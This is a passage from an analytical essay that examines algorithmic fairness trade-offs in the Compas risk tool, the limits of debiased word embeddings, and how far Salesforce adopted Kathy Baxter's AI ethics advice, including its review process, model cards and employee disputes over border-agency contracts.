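| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, with one in five wrong, yet it wrongly flags non-reoffenders in the first group at four times the rate of the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in it, and more flags are wrong in total. Those wrong flags are also spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

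Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flags that are right, and FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses. Then the false positive rate is:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can match only if *p* is the same too, or if the tool makes no mistakes. In the Broward County data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

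A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To raise the second group's rate to 20%, the tool would have to flag another 120 people who won't reoffend, and only half its flags in that group would be right. To lower the first group's rate to 5% with 80% of flags still right, the tool could flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders. Pursuing equal rates can also have perverse results. In the analysis in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), making the risk scores for Black defendants barely better than chance would equalise the rates.

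The conflict is often milder in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers who allowed small differences found many models that nearly met several standards at once. When a large gap remains, someone must decide which error matters more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would give priority to reducing false positives in detention decisions, because each one means holding a person who would not have offended. Missed cases may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look.

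None of this proves that Compas was fair. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes, and arrests also depend on where police patrol. The difference between 51% and 39% may partly reflect policing, which the formula can't correct for.

### Removing factors and separating groups

Baxter's remedy for Compas assumes that particular factors cause the unequal errors and that removing them will help. That would be true if a factor were faulty or unrelated to risk, but the tool in the example above has no faulty factor and its false positive rates still differ. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that in Dressel and Farid's study, both Compas and the untrained people had false positive rates near 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants. Baxter notes that this happened even without race as a factor and blames proxies such as time in jail. The seven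 facts that people saw did not include time in jail, but did include counts of earlier offences. Those counts are probably both a proxy for race and a real sign of risk, so removing them would also make the predictions worse.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when groups reoffend at different rates, removing every trace of group from the data, both overall and within each outcome, also removes everything that predicts reoffending. Suppose 80% of reoffenders and 20% of other people have some feature. Then 50% of the first group above and 32% of the second will have it, so the feature still reveals something about group. The two shares can match only if reoffenders and other people have the feature equally often, and then it doesn't help predict reoffending.

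Elsewhere in the essay, Baxter suggests using different algorithms for different groups if patterns that hold for the majority fail for a minority. This is nearly the opposite of her other advice, because a company would need the information that she wants it to consider removing. She doesn't discuss the conflict. In a later podcast conversation, which NVIDIA summarised on its blog, leaving out race or gender is again one of the ways to correct bias.

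Compas shows why a company might want separate algorithms. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men with a high-risk rating reoffended, but only 47.5% of the women, so the same label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Separate algorithms for each race are much harder to justify. Separate thresholds could equalise the error rates, but two people with identical records could then get different decisions because of their race, which American courts rarely accept.

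Baxter also mentions path-specific counterfactual fairness. Under this standard, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, counting only the unfair ways that group membership can affect the result. This allows more distinctions than deleting a field, but it requires data on group membership, and someone must first decide which ways are unfair. The most workable compromise is to keep that data for testing and decide for each product whether the model may use it.

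### What became of debiased word embeddings

Baxter also recommends debiasing word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar ways end up close together. The numbers also reflect stereotypes in the text they are learned from, so "nurse", for instance, ends up nearer to "she" than to "he". Researchers removed the bias by finding the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and setting each gender-neutral word's position along it to zero, which left "nurse" equally far from both. The corrected embeddings did as well as before on standard tests, so Baxter had good reason to recommend the method in 2018.

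A year later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the correction mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program sorted the 1,000 words that had been most biased into two clusters, using only the numbers that represent each word. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For a second method, which reduced bias during training, the accuracy was 85.6%.

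They also trained a program on 1,000 biased words to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. It was right about 89% of the time for the first method and 97% for the second. A program that ranks job applicants could therefore still learn to prefer words that men tend to use. Removing the gender direction fails because the remaining data still predict gender, just as ZIP codes can still predict race after race is deleted.

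### Language models

That repair was designed for embeddings that give each word one fixed position. Newer language models represent a word differently depending on the words around it, and Wang and Russakovsky note that a standard test for bias in embeddings doesn't work on these models. A language model also has no short list of factors to switch off. A tester can still apply Baxter's idea by changing one detail of a request, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the answers. If a company uses a language model to flag people as risks, the arithmetic of unequal error rates applies as it does to Compas.

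Newer models also differ too much for one rule about amplification to cover them all. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tests models that handle both text and pictures, and compares the people they draw in various professions with labour statistics. Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance between men and women by about 44% relative to American figures. At that rate, an occupation that is 70% male would appear about 79% male. Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced the imbalance. These results concern pictures, and bias in a model's text may differ. But they support Baxter's advice to check a system's results regularly, which a company can do even without access to the training data.

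## How far did Salesforce follow the advice?

### The ethics office

Salesforce made Baxter its full-time AI ethicist in August 2018. In 2019 it hired Paula Goldman to lead the Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Salesforce said in 2020 that her task was to bring ethical principles into how it designs, builds and sells all its software, AI or not. Part I had warned against relying on such an officer alone. Salesforce seems to have agreed, since it also put new employees through an ethics "bootcamp" and offered staff training from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Yoav Schlesinger, who worked with Baxter, described the aim as "moral muscle memory", which is close to Part I's ethical mindset.

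Salesforce's accounts differ on when the Trusted AI Principles appeared. In February 2025, the company dated the first set to 2018. According to its 2020 history, however, only the groundwork was in place by the end of "the first year", which would have ended in the summer of 2019 if it means Baxter's first year in the job. The accounts may both be right if she started drafting in 2018 and the company published the principles later. Salesforce also dates its Ethical Use Advisory Council to 2018 and the office it advises to 2019.

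The five principles (responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive) closely resemble the essays' advice. Under "accountable", Salesforce promises to seek feedback, as Part I recommends. Under "inclusive", it promises to respect the values of everyone affected, "not just those of the creators". Part II gives nearly the same warning when it describes automation bias. In 2023 the company added five principles for generative AI (accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability), which it now also applies to agents. The newer list has no heading for inclusion and covers bias under safety.

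### Workshops, warnings and model cards

Salesforce's nearest equivalent to Part II's pre-mortem is consequence scanning, a workshop in which a product team imagines a new feature's unintended effects and plans how to limit the harm. According to Salesforce, all its product teams had adopted the method by 2020. Baxter's exercise concentrates on abuse, but consequence scanning also covers harm from normal use, such as a lead-scoring tool steering salespeople away from poor neighbourhoods.

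Einstein Discovery, a tool customers use to build predictive models, has a feature that resembles Part II's step on factors. An administrator marks fields such as age, race or gender as sensitive. The software flags other fields that correlate strongly with them as possible proxies, and the administrator decides whether to leave those out. This can catch overlapping fields that Baxter's on-and-off test can miss, such as an applicant's neighbourhood and nearest phone mast.

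The software can warn about a proxy only if the data include the sensitive field, so it can't compare ZIP codes with race if a lender never recorded race. If it checks fields one at a time, as Salesforce's description suggests, it could also miss several fields that each correlate weakly with race but together reveal it. The customer decides whether to act on a warning, so a bank can see one and keep the ZIP codes.

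The ethics staff also got at least one of Salesforce's products changed. They worked with the Marketing Cloud Einstein team to replace advertising aimed at demographic groups with advertising based on interests and behaviour. Interest in makeup is still a proxy for gender, but it does little harm here because men who buy makeup now see the advertisements too.

To make its AI more transparent, Salesforce publishes model cards, short documents that Baxter compares to nutrition labels. By 2020 it had begun publishing them for models that serve many customers. According to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, the cards now extend to the company's own predictive, generative and agentic models. They list intended uses, known limitations, performance and environmental impact. The cards help a business choose a model, but they do much less for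 the people the model scores, who were Part I's main concern. For example, someone turned down by a bank can't learn from a model card what the bank's system inferred about them.

Salesforce's disclosures also need careful reading. Its February 2025 report lists data masking among the safeguards for its agents, but according to a footnote, masking is disabled for agents. Masking hides personal details before a prompt goes to another company's language model.

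### The maturity model

Baxter's *AI Ethics Maturity Model* (2021) is a four-stage plan for building an ethics team. It draws on Salesforce's experience and on conversations that she and Schlesinger had with their counterparts at other large American technology companies.

In the first stage, "ad hoc", an employee asks whether the company should build something, finds allies, and reviews products for willing teams, much as Baxter did. In the second, "organized and repeatable", executives support the work. The company agrees on principles, forms a team, trains staff and adds ethics reviews, often at the end of development. In the third, "managed and sustainable", reviews start early and continue throughout development, and the company measures bias before and after release. In the last, "optimized and innovative", the company sets aside resources for ethics work in its product plans, and poor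 results can block a launch.

Baxter also introduces the term "ethical debt", by analogy with technical debt. Technical debt is the extra work programmers create for themselves by choosing a quick solution. A company incurs ethical debt when it releases something that violates its principles, for instance because nobody tested it for bias. If it later finds that the training data for a hiring tool left out older applicants, it may have to collect new data and retrain the model, or withdraw the tool, which can cost far more than rewriting some code. Baxter wants companies to log such problems formally and schedule the repairs.

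The essays consist largely of questions for employees to ask, and say little about what should happen when the answers are bad. The maturity model gives much firmer advice. In it, Baxter argues that companies should not judge ethics reviewers by product launches or revenue, or penalise them for trying to stop a release. She wants minimum scores for launch, but warns that people can manipulate metrics, so no single number should decide. She also wants companies to monitor harm after release. A facial-recognition system with equal error rates for everyone could still do unequal damage, because a false match may have worse consequences for an innocent Black man than for an innocent white woman. Baxter also says management should require workshops and documentation, which is more prescriptive than the essays' description of ethics as "a mindset, not a checklist".

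Baxter goes too far when she writes that any model that appears completely free of bias will suffer from overfitting, meaning that it has learned accidental details of its training data. A model that gives everyone the same score is useless, but it treats all groups alike and can't have overfitted, because it has learned nothing from the data. Baxter also offers no evidence that companies at the later stages of her maturity model do less harm, so it is best read, like the essays, as advice based on experience.

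### How a review works

The February 2025 report shows how far Salesforce had adopted Baxter's later advice. By Salesforce's description, a review goes as follows:

1. The product team requests a review and answers questions designed to reveal risks.
2. The ethics office scores the answers and gives priority to high-risk products.
3. A product manager from the office meets the team and learns what the product does, how it works and who will use it.
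4. The reviewer lists possible harms and rates each one with and without safeguards.
5. The two teams work out safeguards, and a separate testing team checks them if necessary.
6. Staff file ethical problems as "bugs" in the system engineers use for other faults. Each has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can delay or block the launch.

The last step is the most important because it makes handling ethical problems part of the engineers' ordinary work. The reviewers belong to the ethics office, not the product team, which gives them some of the independence Baxter wanted. Salesforce doesn't disclose how it judges the reviewers' performance or how many launches they have stopped.

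The report describes two product reviews in detail. One covers a sales agent in Agentforce, the company's product for building AI agents. The agent emails potential customers, answers common questions, schedules calls and passes harder questions to a salesperson. The reviewers considered five risks: offensive replies, bias, leaks of customer data, emails that no manager had approved, and people trying to manipulate the agent. The product sends emails in batches after a delay so a manager can read them first. If a question falls outside the agent's topics, a person takes over.

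The reviewers also found a problem they could not yet solve. The product stores each email in the record of the person who received it, so a manager has no good overall view of what the agent is writing. If the agent sends 500 emails and makes the same false promise in 20 of them, the manager may have to open the records one by one to notice the pattern. Finding out whether it answers some groups less helpfully would be even harder, because the manager would have to compare many conversations. Salesforce said it was developing dashboards. In Baxter's terms this was ethical debt, a known problem in a product already in use. The company has since introduced Agentforce Observability, a tool for monitoring when agents hand work to people, but hasn't said whether the tool solves this problem.

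In the other case, a feature summarises students' records for their advisers, and the risk was that it would repeat or amplify stereotypes in the advisers' notes. The team instructed the model to avoid assumptions based on demographics and tested it for bias. The reviewers suggested further tests by the ethics office's specialists and approved the feature, but it is unclear from the account whether the specialists ran those tests before the approval.

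In the year to January 2026, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 capabilities for customers before deployment. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* repeats these figures and mentions the company's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The counts show that reviews have become routine, but they don't measure harm avoided. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many reviews changed or stopped a product, and how many problems came to light after approval. Ernst & Young checked some of the environmental and employee data in the company's report for that year, but not the AI figures.

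Salesforce has published a few results that come closer to measuring harm. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in a marketing feature. Salesforce and a partner also cut biased outputs in another case from 69% to 4%. Salesforce doesn't say how many outputs it tested or what it counted as biased. If the testers chose prompts likely to provoke bias, as such testers usually do, 69% would overstate how often customers saw biased outputs. The drop is still encouraging if the testers used the same prompts before and after.

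### The end of diversity targets

Part I begins with advice to build a diverse team, and in 2021 Baxter still called diversity "your superpower". In March 2025, Salesforce stopped setting diversity goals for hiring. According to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce to End Diversity Hiring Targets After Trump Order* (2025), the change followed President Trump's executive orders against such programmes. The company also removed two statements from its annual financial disclosures, one describing diversity and inclusion as a core value and the other saying that some executives' pay depended on diversity measures. A spokesperson said the company was no longer "specifying representation goals" but remained committed to equality.

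This clearly departs from the policy Baxter recommended, though it doesn't show that Salesforce's teams have become less diverse. It may have little effect on the software, since there is little evidence that programmers' backgrounds determine how biased their models are. Salesforce also kept a version of Part I's fallback of asking a wider range of colleagues. For Agentforce for Service, it had employees from around the world invent varied customers and play them in conversations with the AI to look for bias and cultural mistakes. It now recruits members of its employee equality groups to test new AI features. Testers can find faults in an existing product, but they have less say in what the company builds.

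### The border agencies

Salesforce took on US Customs and Border Protection as a customer in March 2018, the month Part I appeared. That June, after the Trump administration separated immigrant families at the border, more than 650 employees asked Benioff to reconsider the contract, which covered recruiting and communications tools. Some of them spoke to the chief equality officer, Tony Prophet, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). In their petition, quoted in Fortune (2018), the employees wrote of the company's values that "it is easier to uphold them when they are not being tested".

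Benioff replied within about ten days. He called the separations immoral, said Salesforce's software had no part in them, and kept the contract. The company pledged $1 million to help the families. RAICES, a legal-aid organisation in Texas, refused a $250,000 share while the contract continued, and its director called the offer an "effort to buy your way out of ethical responsibility" (Fortune, 2018).

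Benioff's defence addresses only the most direct kind of involvement. Recruiting software can contribute indirectly, by helping an agency hire the people who separate families. Part I's social-systems analysis would include that effect, because it covers the institution that uses the software as well as the software itself.

A similar dispute began in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that Salesforce had pitched its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) recounts that the company proposed to help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents quickly. The following February, at a company event in Las Vegas, Benioff joked to international employees that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter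 asking him to drop any business with the agency. According to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment*, they also objected to a proposal to use AI to vet reports from ICE's tip line.

The company's reported reply dealt with the joke. Its president, Robin Washington, told a staff meeting that Benioff had made "a very bad joke" and that leaders were listening and "appropriately adjusting", according to Briefly's summary of a Business Insider report, Stewart (2026), *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes*. Business Insider also found, according to Latin Times, that the joke was missing from the recording Salesforce posted for staff. When about 100 people protested outside Dreamforce in September 2026, it was still unclear whether the company had dropped the possible ICE work.

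Part I calls for a way to resolve employees' ethical objections. In 2018, employees at least got a decision and a reason they could dispute, although the person who decided was also responsible for the company's sales. In 2026, the reported answer did not settle their main question. 404 Media described a Slack channel, "#airing-of-grievances", where employees could complain to one another, but nobody there could cancel a sale. One worker quoted by the Guardian worried about retaliation for speaking out.

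Salesforce has formal procedures, but they are poorly suited to this kind of objection. Its ethics hotline takes complaints about breaches of the code of conduct, and selling recruitment software to a government agency probably isn't one. A product reviewer couldn't file the sale as a bug either, since the software may work as intended. The Ethical Use Advisory Council, which includes outside experts and frontline employees, could consider the question, but it can only advise. If the council has discussed ICE, Salesforce hasn't published the council's view. The company has therefore not provided what Part I asked for on the choice of customers.

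### Influence or coincidence?

Baxter's role at Salesforce is the best evidence that the essays' ideas influenced the company. She helped shape its principles and led its AI ethics team with Schlesinger, and when Salesforce announced the maturity model, it credited her vision with leading to the team's creation. But the essays may have added little to her influence. She had been advising product teams since 2016 and might have made the same case to executives even if she had published nothing.

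Some of the methods came from other organisations. Doteveryone, a British think tank, developed consequence scanning, and researchers at Google proposed model cards. In the maturity model, Baxter also recommends two methods from Microsoft, whose list of biases she had used in Part II. Other companies could have adopted all of these without reading her. Salesforce may likewise have learned to look for proxies from the lead-scoring model that favoured people called John, rather than from Part II.

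The staff protest of June 2018 may also explain why Salesforce created the ethics office. It came after the essays but before Goldman's arrival, and it gave executives an obvious reason to want someone in charge of ethical questions. Salesforce's 2020 history doesn't mention the protest and traces the office to Benioff's vision for AI and Baxter's initiative. The order of events doesn't show which of these mattered most.

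Salesforce says that in 2017 it weighed facial recognition's accuracy, bias and risks to privacy, and chose not to develop it. This is the company's best example of asking whether to build something at all. The decision came before Part I, so the essays can't have caused it, although the date comes from an account eight years later. Baxter was already advising Einstein teams in 2017, so she may have had some part in the decision.

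Salesforce went further than the essays in restricting its customers. Baxter wrote mainly for people who build AI, but Salesforce sells it to other businesses, which decide how to use it. Salesforce introduced an AI Acceptable Use Policy for generative AI in 2023 and updated it for agents in 2024. Under the policy, customers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI. They may not use the tools to make automated decisions with legal effects or to predict someone's protected characteristics, such as race. They also need a qualified professional's approval before giving anyone individual medical, legal or financial advice generated by AI.

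These rules would cover some of the uses in lending and the courts that worried Baxter, if the customer used generative AI. They don't clearly rule out helping ICE recruit officers or sort tips, because they mostly restrict what customers do with the software, not who the customers are. Salesforce says it wrote the policy to protect customers and communities, and to fit industry standards, regulations and the terms of the companies that supply its language models. Suppliers' terms are a commercial reason for such rules that the essays did not anticipate.
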